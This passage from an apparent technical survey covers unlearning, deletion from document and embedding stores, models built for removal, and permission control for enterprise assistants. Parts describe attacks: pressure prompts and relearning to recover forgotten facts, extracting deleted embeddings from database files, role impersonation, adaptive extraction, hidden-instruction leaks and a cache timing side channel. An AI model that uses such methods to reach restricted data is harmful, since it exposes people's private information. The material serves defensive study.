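Relearning requires the ability to train the model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue that an attacker with this ability is a much stronger threat than a user who can only send questions to a hosted model. BLADE resists such users better than it resists relearning. When the researchers added instructions meant to pressure the model into answering, BLADE gave largely correct answers to only 2–3% of questions about forgotten authors, compared with 11–26% for RMU. DareU also passed a test with reworded questions, reproducing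 slightly less of the reference answers than a retrained model did.

Suppression may therefore achieve the practical aim for a hosted model even if the record remains. Data protection law leaves some room for this argument, since the test in Opinion 28/2024 is what people could reasonably extract, and it distinguishes a model open to the public from one that only a company's employees can use. The Munich court's reasoning leaves less room, because it counts memorised lyrics in the model as a copy whether or not anyone asks for them.

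The argument also depends on outsiders being unable to obtain or alter the weights. It fails for open-weight models, and it weakens if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model or if someone steals the weights. The provider can also undo the suppression by accident, because hosted models receive regular updates and Yoon and colleagues' results show that harmless training data can restore forgotten answers. A provider that relies on suppression should therefore repeat its tests after every update.

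A company that added the knowledge itself can usually do better by going back to the model it started from and fine-tuning again without the Heron memo, provided it has kept its training data and the original model didn't already contain the figure. In Lu and colleagues' experiment on TOFU, this took about 20 minutes, compared with eight for DareU. For a deletion request that covers one memo, meeting the standard exactly is worth the extra twelve minutes. For a fact learned in pretraining, only the developer could retrain, and Lu and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million.

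## Deleting from a document store, and models built for removal

Deleting the Heron memo from a document store takes one command and no training. But that command rarely deletes every copy of the memo, and the model's weights may also contain the fact. Some researchers have therefore designed models that keep more of their facts in a store, or in parts of the network that an operator can switch off. Removing a fact from these models is fast and damages related knowledge less than unlearning does, but most of the evidence comes from small models.

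### The copies that retrieval leaves behind

Deleting the original file can leave the Heron memo's text in the search index, the logs and the caches. An assistant's saved notes may repeat the budget figure, and backups keep earlier versions of everything. If the company has fine-tuned a model or trained an adapter on the memo, it also has to deal with those weights and any synthetic text it generated for the training.

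Summaries are probably the easiest to miss. A digest of twenty project memos may give Heron's budget without naming the memo it came from, so a search for the memo's title won't find the digest. A company can avoid this by having its software record the sources of every summary, passage and training example it creates. It also needs a list of past deletions, so it can repeat them after restoring a backup.

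Even if the company finds every copy, the fact may still be in the model's weights from pretraining. That is unlikely for a private budget but quite possible for the life story of a public figure.

#### Records that search no longer returns

Many embedding databases link each embedding to its near neighbours in a graph, and a search follows these links. Removing an embedding would break some of the paths, so the software often just marks the record as deleted and leaves it out of search results.

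Deleting a record from a document store does keep it away from the model. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) ran 270 deletion trials on five database systems, and the deleted record never appeared in the top 40 results. They also argue that a deleted record continues to influence searches, because the average embedding of the top five results shifted more when they deleted the top result than when they deleted a similar record outside the top five. That shift seems to reflect the document's absence, since removing one of five results changes their average in any database. The shift also persisted after they rebuilt the index, and an index built from only the remaining records can't contain traces of the deleted one.

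Someone who can read the database's files is a more serious concern. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia texts in the database ChromaDB and deleted 500. The files stayed the same size, and the researchers extracted all 500 deleted embeddings from them. The index they tested from FAISS, a search library, had no delete function. They couldn't read the files of a third system, Weaviate, but those files grew after the deletion, which suggests the embeddings were still there.

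Software can partly turn an embedding back into text. From 98 deleted biographies of living people, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places. To rule out similar records as the source, they examined 50 deleted texts containing names or places that appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered at least one of those names or places from nine of the texts. The same software recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes written in medical shorthand, so the risk depends on how well the software suits the text. An attacker also needs the files, which could come from an insider or a stolen backup.

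Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when someone requests deletion. This reduced recovery to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. It also makes old backups of the embeddings unreadable, unless they include the key. The key needs careful handling, because the researchers found that an ordinary database deletion left parts of it on the disk.

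### Models that look facts up instead of memorising them

None of these measures affects what the model learned in pretraining. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. Later papers call this design a limited memory language model, or LMLM.

The researchers had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, trained a smaller model on the results, and used it to mark facts throughout Wikipedia. Each fact became one of 54.6 million database entries, with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Heron, budget, €4.2 million". In the training text, a lookup command came before each value, and the loss excluded the value. Training therefore rewarded the model for looking up Heron's budget but not for predicting the figure.

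An LMLM with 382 million weights wrote biographies in which a trusted source supported 31.9% of the claims, compared with 14.0% for a standard model of the same size. An operator can delete a fact by deleting its database entry. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, this method passed the statistical test for forgetting without harming the model's other abilities.

#### Deleted facts that a neighbouring entry restores

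In each of 12,228 tests for *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) deleted a fact from the database, along with any entries that stated it under other names, and asked the released LMLM about it with and without database access.

With the original database, the model still answered 0.7% of the questions correctly after deletion. With small databases that the researchers built, it answered between 3.7% and 13.6% correctly. The highest rate came from databases with extra entries that pointed to the same answers. After the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, for example, the search found another that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of government. Such matches were more likely because the software was set to return the closest entry even when none was similar enough.

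A model may still give an answer after the record containing it has been successfully deleted, because the same information may also be in a separate record that nobody asked to remove.

Without database access, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. This is weak evidence that the weights didn't contain the facts, because the model had little chance to use them. The settings still pushed it to write lookup commands, which now returned "unknown". A better test would stop the model from attempting a lookup.

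### Co-LMLM

Many facts don't fit neatly into a subject, a relation and a value. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, instead let a database entry hold any short stretch of text. Their software puts markers around each factual phrase in the training text and writes a question that the phrase answers. The loss is

L(θ) = −∑ₜ∉M log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) + 0.25 L_match,

where M contains the positions of the marked facts and their closing markers. The first part is the ordinary pretraining loss with those positions left out. It still includes the opening marker, because the model has to learn when to start a lookup.

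The second part teaches the model what to look up. At each opening marker, the model's last layer produces a list of numbers, f, which serves as the search query. The model also produces a list q for the question that the fact answers. For fact i, training reduces

−log [ exp(fᵢ · qᵢ / τ) / ∑ₖ exp(fᵢ · qₖ / τ) ],

where k runs over all the questions in the batch and τ is a constant. This pulls fᵢ towards its own question and away from the others. L_match averages this with a second term that swaps the roles of f and q.

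After training, the researchers ran the model over its training text again and stored the query from each opening marker alongside the fact that followed it. This produced about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, each linked to its source document. When the model writes "Heron's budget is" and produces an opening marker, software finds the stored query closest to the model's current one and inserts the fact stored with it, "€4.2 million". The model then copies or rephrases the figure in its answer.

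#### Accuracy with and without the store

The table gives scores out of 100 for models with 360 million weights. TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA are sets of factual questions. In T-REx, the model supplies the missing end of a factual sentence. FactScore is the share of supported claims in biographies.

| Training text and model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
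| Wikipedia, standard model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Wikipedia, Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Wikipedia, Co-LMLM with store disabled | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |
| Web text, standard model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 11.9 |
| Web text, Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Web text, Co-LMLM with store disabled | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The standard models had no store, so much of Co-LMLM's advantage comes from being able to look things up. When Feldman and colleagues gave the standard web-text model four Wikipedia passages per question, it scored 42.5 on TriviaQA, higher than Co-LMLM, but only 15.3 on SimpleQA. Giving Co-LMLM the same passages raised its scores to 48.8 on TriviaQA and 27.8 on SimpleQA, so the two methods can work together.

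Most of Co-LMLM's mistakes come from the search. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, it got 45 wrong. In 32 of these it retrieved the wrong text, in 12 it never looked up the relevant fact, and in one it retrieved the right text but failed to use it.

#### Whether the facts have left the weights

Feldman and colleagues disabled the store by preventing the model from producing the markers. They conclude from the drop in scores that factual knowledge has moved from the weights to the store, but the results support a weaker conclusion.

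The Wikipedia models are a poor test because even the standard model learned so little. It scored only 7.5 on TriviaQA, compared with 6.0 for Co-LMLM without the store. The web-text models are a better test. The standard model scored 18.6 and Co-LMLM 9.2, which suggests that the method kept out a good deal of what a standard model would have learned. On PopQA, however, the gap was only 1.6 points, and Co-LMLM could still complete a third of the T-REx sentences. Some of those completions may be good guesses, since a model can complete "Jaideep Sahni is an Indian" with "actor" without having learned anything about the person.

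The scores without the store could also understate what the weights contain. Co-LMLM has learned to look facts up, so it may do badly when it has to state them unaided, even if its weights hold some record of them. A relearning test could help show whether the weights contain that knowledge.

Some facts stay in the training loss because the software that marks facts misses them. In a check of 25 Wikipedia documents, it missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If that rate holds for web text, the larger store of 2.2 billion entries would correspond to tens of millions of missed facts. The model wouldn't learn most facts it saw only once, but it could learn those the software missed repeatedly, and deleting database entries would not remove them from the model.

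Feldman and colleagues also tested deletion on TOFU. They fine-tuned Co-LMLM on TOFU's invented authors, added facts about them to the store, and then deleted the entries for 5% of them. The test showed no clear difference between the resulting model and one that had never trained on those authors, and the model kept its knowledge of the rest. The result is encouraging, but Raeesi and Roed point out that TOFU is an easy case because it has few neighbouring entries that could restore a deleted answer.

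### Separate neurons for each source

A second approach keeps facts in the network but gives each source its own set of neurons. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tried a strict version, in which repeated texts could change only a reserved group of neurons and other texts could change only the rest. The model learned less, because most of its neurons were not trained on the repeated texts. Removing the reserved neurons then damaged it further, since the others had come to depend on them.

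They had more success when they let most neurons learn from everything and switched on a few extra neurons, called sinks, whenever a particular text appeared. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed just over half of the gap between the model's loss on repeated stories and its loss on new ones, so the shared neurons had still memorised a good deal.

Natively unlearnable LLMs, or NULLs, the 2026 design from Ghosal and colleagues, tie the sinks to sources. In the main experiment, a model with one billion weights trained on about six million Wikipedia articles and treated each as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, of which each article used 100. A random number generator, with the article's title as its starting point, chose the 100. If h is the list of neuron outputs and m(s) is a list with a 1 for every neuron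 that source s may use and a 0 for every other, the layer passes on

h × m(s),

multiplied position by position. Since the generator always makes the same choice for the same title, the model doesn't have to store six million lists.

Any two articles have on average

100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

sinks in common in each layer. The shared neurons train on every article, so updates from millions of other texts keep disturbing what they learn about a fact that appears in only one. The article's own sinks are active for only about one in 80 of the other articles, so they learn the fact faster and hold on to it. Once they predict it well, the loss on that fact is low and the shared neurons have little reason to learn it. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the shared neurons instead.

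#### Comparison with retraining

To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues blocked its sinks and used the sinks of the most similar remaining article instead. They tested the result with fill-in-the-blank questions and counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average wrong one. They also trained a second model without the target articles.

Blocking the sinks removed the facts that the retrained model didn't know, but kept those that also appeared in other articles or that the retrained model could work out from other text. This is much stronger evidence than a low score on the deleted material alone, because it shows that the method preserved what a retrained model would still know. By contrast, NPO and gradient ascent removed facts in similar articles about as fast as those in the target. NULLs also matched a standard model on four general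 tests, averaging 56.0% compared with the standard model's 55.5%.

The second experiment used the seven *Harry Potter* books as one source, alongside web text grouped into 5,000 topics. With the books' sinks blocked, the model predicted the text of the books about as well as a model trained without them. Prompts optimised to extract passages worked no better on the blocked model than on the one trained without the books. In a relearning test, training on part of the books improved both models' predictions of the rest at about the same rate, while a model treated with NPO recovered within ten steps.

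#### Blocked sinks and deleted sinks

Blocking a source's sinks doesn't erase them. Anyone with the model's weights and code could enter the article's title, regenerate its list of sinks and switch them on again. The relearning test kept the sinks blocked, so it doesn't cover this kind of attacker. Blocking might also not satisfy an order against storage, such as the Munich court's.

Ghosal and colleagues say that an operator can remove a source permanently by setting its sinks' weights to zero, but their tests only blocked the sinks. Permanent removal would affect other sources, because with six million articles, each sink serves about 75,000. One deletion would cost every other article an average of 1.25 of its 100 sinks per layer. After n deletions, the share of sinks still working would be about

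(1 − 1/80)ⁿ,

which falls to one half after 55 deletions. An operator that expects thousands of requests would need a much larger pool or would have to rely on blocking. Grouping articles into larger sources would reduce the number of separate deletions, but each would remove more.

#### Choosing the sinks when a question arrives

A person or program also has to choose which source's sinks to switch on for each question. Ghosal and colleagues propose choosing the source whose embedding is most similar to the prompt's. This is a form of retrieval and can fail in the same way. If an employee asks about Heron's budget and the software switches on the sinks for a similar project, the model may be unable to give the figure even though its weights contain it.

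The problem is worse for questions that involve several sources. Comparing the budgets of Heron and Ibis would require both memos' sinks, but the proposed method switches on only one set. The accuracy tests with active sinks always used the correct source, so they don't show how often the wrong source would be chosen in practice.

### Removable memories and modules

In key deletion, the removable part of the model is outside the main network. In *Models Designed to Forget*, Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) gave each training image its own entry in a memory. Each entry has a key, which is an embedding of the image, and a list of numbers learned during training. To classify a new image, the model finds the entries with the most similar keys and combines the predictions it makes with each. Deleting a training image means deleting its entry.

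The researchers removed 10% of the training images and compared the result with a retrained model on four measures, including whether an attacker could tell which images had been in the training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the average difference from the retrained model was 0.56 points, compared with 2.71 for the best ordinary unlearning method. Unlike blocking a sink, this method erases the entry. But the shared weights were also trained on the deleted images, and Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee that those weights are free of traces. They tested only image classifiers. Applying the method to a language model would require a way to decide what counts as one entry, because a document can contain many facts, any of which may also appear in other documents.

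*FlexOlmo* (2025) separates sources more completely. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains several modules, called experts, and a router that sends each token to some of them. Each data owner trains an expert on its own data without sharing it, and the developer combines the experts without training them together. An operator can later include or exclude any expert without further training. Adding the owners' experts to one trained on public data improved results by a relative average of 41%.

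If a data owner withdraws, the operator can delete that owner's expert, and the other experts were never trained on the owner's data. Removing the expert is closer to true deletion than blocking sinks, although the operator would also have to check whether the router contains anything derived from the data. The drawback is that this method removes only whole experts. Deleting the Heron memo from the finance department's expert would still mean retraining that expert or using one of the unlearning methods. Ghosal and colleagues add that the number of weights grows with the number of sources, which would make six million separate experts impractical, and that separate training prevents sources from improving a shared set of skills.

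### Larger models and later training

The main tests of Co-LMLM and NULLs used models with 360 million and one billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Larger models generally retain more facts, so they might learn more from unmarked text or store more in their shared neurons. Small experiments with memorization sinks provide a little evidence in the other direction, because removing the sinks did less damage to larger models. Neither result shows what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

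Later training, such as training to follow instructions, is another open problem. Co-LMLM's search queries come from the model's own internal numbers, so changing the weights could stop new queries from matching the stored ones. The developer might then have to run the model over the entire collection again. Feldman and colleagues list adapting the store after fine-tuning as future work.

In NULLs, further training could move facts from the sinks into the shared neurons. If the developer later trains the model on example conversations that quote the Heron memo but aren't labeled as coming from it, the shared neurons could learn the budget, and blocking the memo's sinks would no longer remove that information. Ghosal and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to later training to keep each source's information in place, but they haven't tested one.

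The developer of a NULLs model also has to define the sources before pretraining. If each source is a Wikipedia article, the operator can easily remove an article. But if a person appears in 40 articles and asks the operator to delete only the sentences about them, the request does not match any of the model's sources.

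## Controlling which users can reach which knowledge

Retrieval lets a company control each user's access to knowledge, which a single fine-tuned model does not. That control depends on accurate permission records and has to cover everyone who will see the answer.

### The all-documents rule

Most office file systems attach an access control list to each document, naming the people or groups who may read it. Fine-tuning loses this information because it mixes all the documents into one set of weights. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, proposes that a company may give someone a model tuned on private documents only if that person may read every one of them.

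The rule works whatever the model has learned, because anything a user extracts from the weights, word for word or in paraphrase, comes from documents the user could already open. The rule assumes that the original model learned only from public text and that the access control lists are correct.

Bhatt and colleagues describe the permissions as a graph, with users on one side, documents on the other, and a link wherever a user may read a document. A biclique is a set of users and a set of documents in which every user is linked to every document. The company can safely train a model on the documents in any biclique and share it with the users in that biclique.

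Suppose a company has five documents and four employees.

| Document | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| D5 | Yes | No | No | No |

The graph has 14 links. If the company trains only one model, these are its main options:

| Users who get the model | Documents in its training data | Links served |
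|---|---|---|
| All four | D1, D2 | 8 |
| Alice, Charlie, Dana | D1, D2, D4 | 9 |
| Alice, Charlie | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 8 |
| Alice | All five | 5 |

The best model is trained on three documents and available to three users, which covers 9 of the 14 links between users and documents. Bob can't use it, and it isn't trained on D3 or D5. Adding D3 to its training data would mean removing Dana's access.

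Retrieval can serve all 14 links because software can search a different set of documents for each person. The company could match this with four tuned models, one per employee, but Bhatt and colleagues think a separate model for every user would be far too expensive for a real company.

#### Finding a good set of users and documents

No known algorithm quickly finds the largest biclique in every large graph, so Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut. For each distinct access control list, software gathers all the documents that everyone on the list can read, then adds any other users who can read all of those documents. It keeps the result with the most links. In the example, this produces the four rows of the second table.

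The shortcut can miss the best answer. If one document is open to Alice, Bob and Charlie, and another to Alice, Bob and Dana, it finds only sets of three users with one document, which have three links each. It misses the set of Alice and Bob with both documents, which has four. Bhatt and colleagues expect the shortcut to work well in companies where a few access control lists govern most files. Counting links also treats all documents as equally useful, so they suggest giving important ones more weight.

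Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, which lets customers fine-tune models on their own files. *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* (Chandra, 2025) says the product compares who can read the training data with who can use the model. According to Microsoft's instructions, the person building the model chooses which groups will use it, and the software leaves out any file those groups can't read. It also suggests other groups that would let it include more files.

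Permissions can change after training. If Dana loses access to D4, the company has to take the model away from her, because it can't easily remove D4 from the weights. The model then serves only six of the remaining 13 links, while a newly trained one could serve eight. Bhatt and colleagues leave permission changes to future work.

#### Weaker protection for a tuned model

Bhatt and colleagues argue that if a company trains a model on everything, other ways of preventing leaks aren't reliable. Removing names and phone numbers from the training text doesn't hide a business strategy. A filter on the model's answers can detect a card number, but it can't determine whether an answer came from a file the user isn't allowed to read.

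Differential privacy, which usually adds noise during training, offers a mathematical limit. In its basic form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For k records, the factor grows to

e^(kε).

With ε = 0.1, one file can change a probability by at most about 11%, but 100 related files can change it by a factor of up to about 22,000. Companies often restrict whole collections, such as all personnel files. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that protecting information on that scale would make the model too inaccurate to use.

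### Permission-filtered retrieval

To apply permissions, a retrieval system can store each document's access control list with its passages and search only the passages the user may read. It can also keep a separate index for each group of users, or search everything and discard forbidden passages before they reach the model.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that filtering after the search is inadequate on its own, because a single error in the filter exposes a restricted passage to the model. It recommends separate indexes for the most sensitive files, although these require duplicate copies and the number of indexes grows as permissions overlap. Its example system filters during the search and checks again afterwards.

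Filtering only after the search can also make answers worse. Suppose the search returns 20 passages, and the user may read 5% of the collection. If permissions have nothing to do with relevance, an average of one passage survives the filter, and the chance that none survives is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Filtering first avoids this problem, which would mostly affect employees with narrow permissions.

Some newer designs build the permissions into the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that rotate all the embeddings under one policy in the same way. If R is the rotation, then

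(Rq) · (Rx) = q · x,

so a question q rotated for that policy still finds the right passage x. A question rotated for another policy gets scores that no longer reflect similarity. But rotation leaves the distances between embeddings unchanged, so anyone who copies the index can still see which documents resemble each other.

Databases need finer checks because a user may be allowed to see only some rows or columns of a table. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends running these checks outside the language model and before the query. They should also come before any clarifying question. If an employee asks about Heron and the assistant replies "Do you mean the Heron project or the Heron acquisition?", it has revealed the acquisition before checking whether the employee is allowed to know about it.

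#### Stale lists and over-shared files

A search index often keeps its own copy of document permissions. If software has split a document into 40 passages, removing one person's access means updating 40 records, and until that happens, the person's searches can still return passages from the document. Checking the file system's current permissions before returning results would prevent this but add some delay.

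Summaries need permissions too. Only people allowed to read all twenty project memos should be able to read a digest of them, unless someone has approved it for a wider audience. If the digest instead inherits the permissions of the folder where it is saved, anyone with access to that folder could learn Heron's budget.

Even an up-to-date access list can let in too many people. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, but this is often much more than anyone intended. Common causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. Such files used to be partly protected because they were hard to find, and an assistant makes finding them much easier.

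Evidence on how often this causes leaks is thin. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had access, but the article gives no count. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by the software company CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. The survey measures concern about leaks rather than how often they happen. A permission filter can't correct over-sharing because it follows the existing access lists, so a company has to review those lists before connecting an assistant to its files.

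#### Everyone who will see the answer

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to draft an email to Bob. If the software checks only Alice's permissions, it may retrieve D5, and the draft may repeat something that Bob isn't allowed to know. Bhatt and colleagues would therefore require permission from everyone involved. If P is the set of participants, the documents available to the model are

⋂ᵤ∈P Docs(u),

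where Docs(u) is the set that user u may read. Alice can use all five documents when she works alone, three when she writes to Dana, and two when she writes to Bob.

If a document fails this test, the assistant can ask Alice for explicit consent to use it, provided she reviews drafts before sending them. If the assistant sends emails automatically, it has to leave the document out. The test covers anyone copied on the email and, when the assistant writes in a shared document, everyone who can read that document. A tuned model has to pass the same test. If Bob works for another company, there may be no tuned model that passes, and the system would have to use a general one.

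Hidden instructions in documents, messages or links can also cause leaks. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) records one such flaw, which Microsoft has fixed.

### A failure in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that users had labelled confidential, despite their organisations' policies to keep such messages away from it. John attributes the failure to a code error that affected messages in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January 2026. According to TahawulTech, a notice about the failure also appeared on a support site for health service staff in England. The health service said no patient information had been exposed.

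Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Microsoft fixed the error and maintained that no unauthorised access had occurred. Microsoft's claim is plausible, since the affected folders belonged to the people using the assistant. But the organisations had wanted to keep the assistant from processing these messages at all, and that control failed. An organisation that relies on such labels could test them regularly by labelling a harmless message and asking the assistant to summarise it.

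### Models that enforce permissions themselves

Access control lists usually apply to whole documents, but one document can contain both permitted and forbidden facts. A hospital accountant may need the bill in a patient's file but not the diagnosis. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that a model can infer sensitive facts by combining fragments that each seem harmless. A model that took the user's role into account could, in principle, give only the permitted part of an answer.

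#### Training on roles

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat et al., 2025) tests whether fine-tuning can teach models the permissions of organisations with 20 roles. The researchers fine-tuned six models of three to eight billion weights on examples that paired a request and a role with an answer or a refusal. On one of their two kinds of data, the models granted 24–34% of forbidden requests and refused 17–23% of permitted ones. The test was hard because the researchers had assigned permissions by grouping similar requests, so the models had to infer an unwritten policy.

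Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, gave models the policy in writing. The models had to turn questions into database queries and refuse any that needed tables or columns closed to the user's role. The researchers scored refusals with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of refusals that were correct and R is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. A perfect score is 1. They used two collections of databases, Spider and BIRD.

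| Method | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one step | 0.797 | 0.701 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a separate check of the query | 0.877 | 0.852 |
| Mistral 7B, one step | 0.599 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B, with a separate check of the query | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on Spider | 0.933 | 0.663 |

Fine-tuning worked best on the kind of database used in training but transferred poorly to other kinds. On BIRD, the fine-tuned model let through 19% of forbidden requests, and 44% of its refusals were wrong. Longer policies also caused more errors. The fine-tuned model's score on BIRD fell from 0.77 with short policies to 0.55 with long ones.

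Klisura and colleagues produced this test's correct decisions with an ordinary program that compared each reference query with the role's permissions. A similar program could check the model's own query before the database runs it, so a language model adds little as a guard when permissions are this precise. It is more useful when documents lack reliable labels. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a language-model filter intended to work without a trained document classifier and measured 85% accuracy on synthetic roles.

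Newer models do better when they are reminded to check a user's authorisation. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents confirm that a user is authorised before they open restricted material. On tasks that required this, a checklist raised every model's success rate to between 97.2% and 100% and eliminated nearly all premature reads. The agents could evidently apply the rule, so their mistakes without the checklist probably came from acting before they had considered it. An agent with a 97.2% success rate would still fail 28 of every 1,000 tasks.

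#### An adapter for each domain

Another approach divides private knowledge among adapters. Klisura and colleagues describe Permissioned LLMs, a 2025 method that gives each domain its own adapter, where a domain is a group of records that require the same credentials. AdapterSwap, a related method, selects and combines adapters when a question arrives.

If software outside the model selects the adapters, this approach can follow the all-documents rule exactly. In the five-document example, D1 and D2 would share an adapter because their access control lists are identical, and D3, D4 and D5 would have one each. Alice's questions would use all four adapters, Charlie's three, Dana's two and Bob's one. Together, the four adapters would serve all 14 links.

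Some permission changes would also be easy. If Dana lost access to D4, the company could stop loading that adapter for her. But if she lost access to D2 and not D1, the company would have to retrain the adapter trained on both. A large company might need thousands of adapters, one for every distinct access list.

The bigger problem is accuracy. With training as light as in the adapter tests by Tang, Ni and colleagues, a company would have exact control over access, but the model would barely have learned the knowledge. Training the domains separately also gives the model no practice in connecting facts from D3 with facts from D4.

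#### Activation steering

Activation steering changes the numbers inside a model while it answers and leaves its weights alone. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces recognisably different internal numbers depending on the permissions given with it. For each permission class p, they averaged these numbers over sample questions to get a reference point, c_p. When a new question arrives, software measures how far the model's current numbers, h, are from the user's reference point. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is large, the software refuses. In between, it replaces h with

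h + α(c_p − h) − β ∑ⱼ (cⱼ − h),

where j runs over the classes closed to the user, and α and β set the strength of the change. This moves h towards the user's own class and away from the others.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small correction for each permission level and tested this method on hospital records, with both permitted and restricted fields in the prompt. The table shows how often the models disclosed restricted information in that test, and how often attackers pretending to have another role succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' test.

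| Test and model | No permission rules | Rules in the prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| Hospital records, Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Impersonation, Llama 3 8B | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| Impersonation, Qwen3 8B | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| Impersonation, Gemma 7B | 89.4% | 31.0% | 8.4% |

Steering greatly reduced leaks in both tests and preserved the useful parts of the answers. On the hospital records, Llama's F1 score for permitted information was 0.828 with steering and 0.832 with rules in the prompt. Qwen's was 0.804 with steering and 0.538 with rules in the prompt. But these are small models, and about one in ten impersonation attempts still succeeded.

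#### Why a low leak rate may not be enough

Bhatt and colleagues object that filters, special training and similar defences are probabilistic, so they reduce the chance of a leak without ruling it out. If n independent tests produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests, that is 0.3%, or 30 leaks in 10,000 questions.

People who want restricted information can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, 50 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

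1 − 0.975⁵⁰ ≈ 72%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from failures and change the wording. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that stopped a retrieval system from copying long stretches of text. An attacker who adapted each question to the previous answers still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts in three questions.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) argues that a language model can't be trusted to decide who should receive a document. It proposes a gate between the assistant and the document store. The gate applies a written policy without reading the user's request, so no wording of the request can open it.

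Ordinary permission checks also fail, as Copilot's code error and stale lists show. Their advantage is that an engineer can usually reproduce a failure, find the faulty rule and correct it. Sun and colleagues accept that steering offers no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access control, not replace it. A company could use a permission check to decide which documents enter the context window, and steering to reduce leaks from documents that mix permitted and restricted facts.

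### Long prompts, saved notes and shared caches

With long-context prompting, the only good time for software to apply permissions is when it loads the files. After that, the model has access to everything in them. In the hospital test, models without permission rules disclosed restricted fields about 97% of the time. An application should therefore load only the finance files that the user may read, not the whole finance folder.

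Shared conversations are harder to control because the participants can change. Suppose Alice starts a conversation using D5, and Bob, who isn't allowed to see D5, joins later. D5 is still in the context window, so the next answer may draw on it even if the application hides the earlier messages from Bob. The application has to remove D5 and any answers or summaries based on it, or start a new conversation.

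#### Notes that outlast a conversation

If Alice's assistant saves a note of Heron's budget in a memory shared by her team, the assistant may repeat the figure to a colleague who isn't allowed to see the memo. Each note therefore needs permissions based on its sources, as a summary does.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested two memory systems that check permissions before ranking saved items. None of the 200,000 prompts they assembled contained a forbidden item, while a system without permission checks put forbidden items into 82% of its 100,000 prompts. The test was built around forbidden items, so the 82% figure doesn't show how often such leaks happen in offices.

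The checks also improved the search. On average, the share of relevant, permitted items in the top five results was 0.298 higher than without checks, probably because forbidden items no longer took up places. It was 0.233 higher than in a system that kept every conversation's memory separate, which prevented leaks but lost useful information. Filtering after the search found just as many permitted items as filtering first, but the test had only eight distracting items per search, too few to fill the 20 places the filter examined.

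#### Caches shared between users

Prompt caching can reveal what other users have sent, even if the model never repeats it, because a cached prompt usually takes less time to process. If several users share a cache, one can guess how another's prompt begins, send the guess, and see whether the answer starts sooner than usual.

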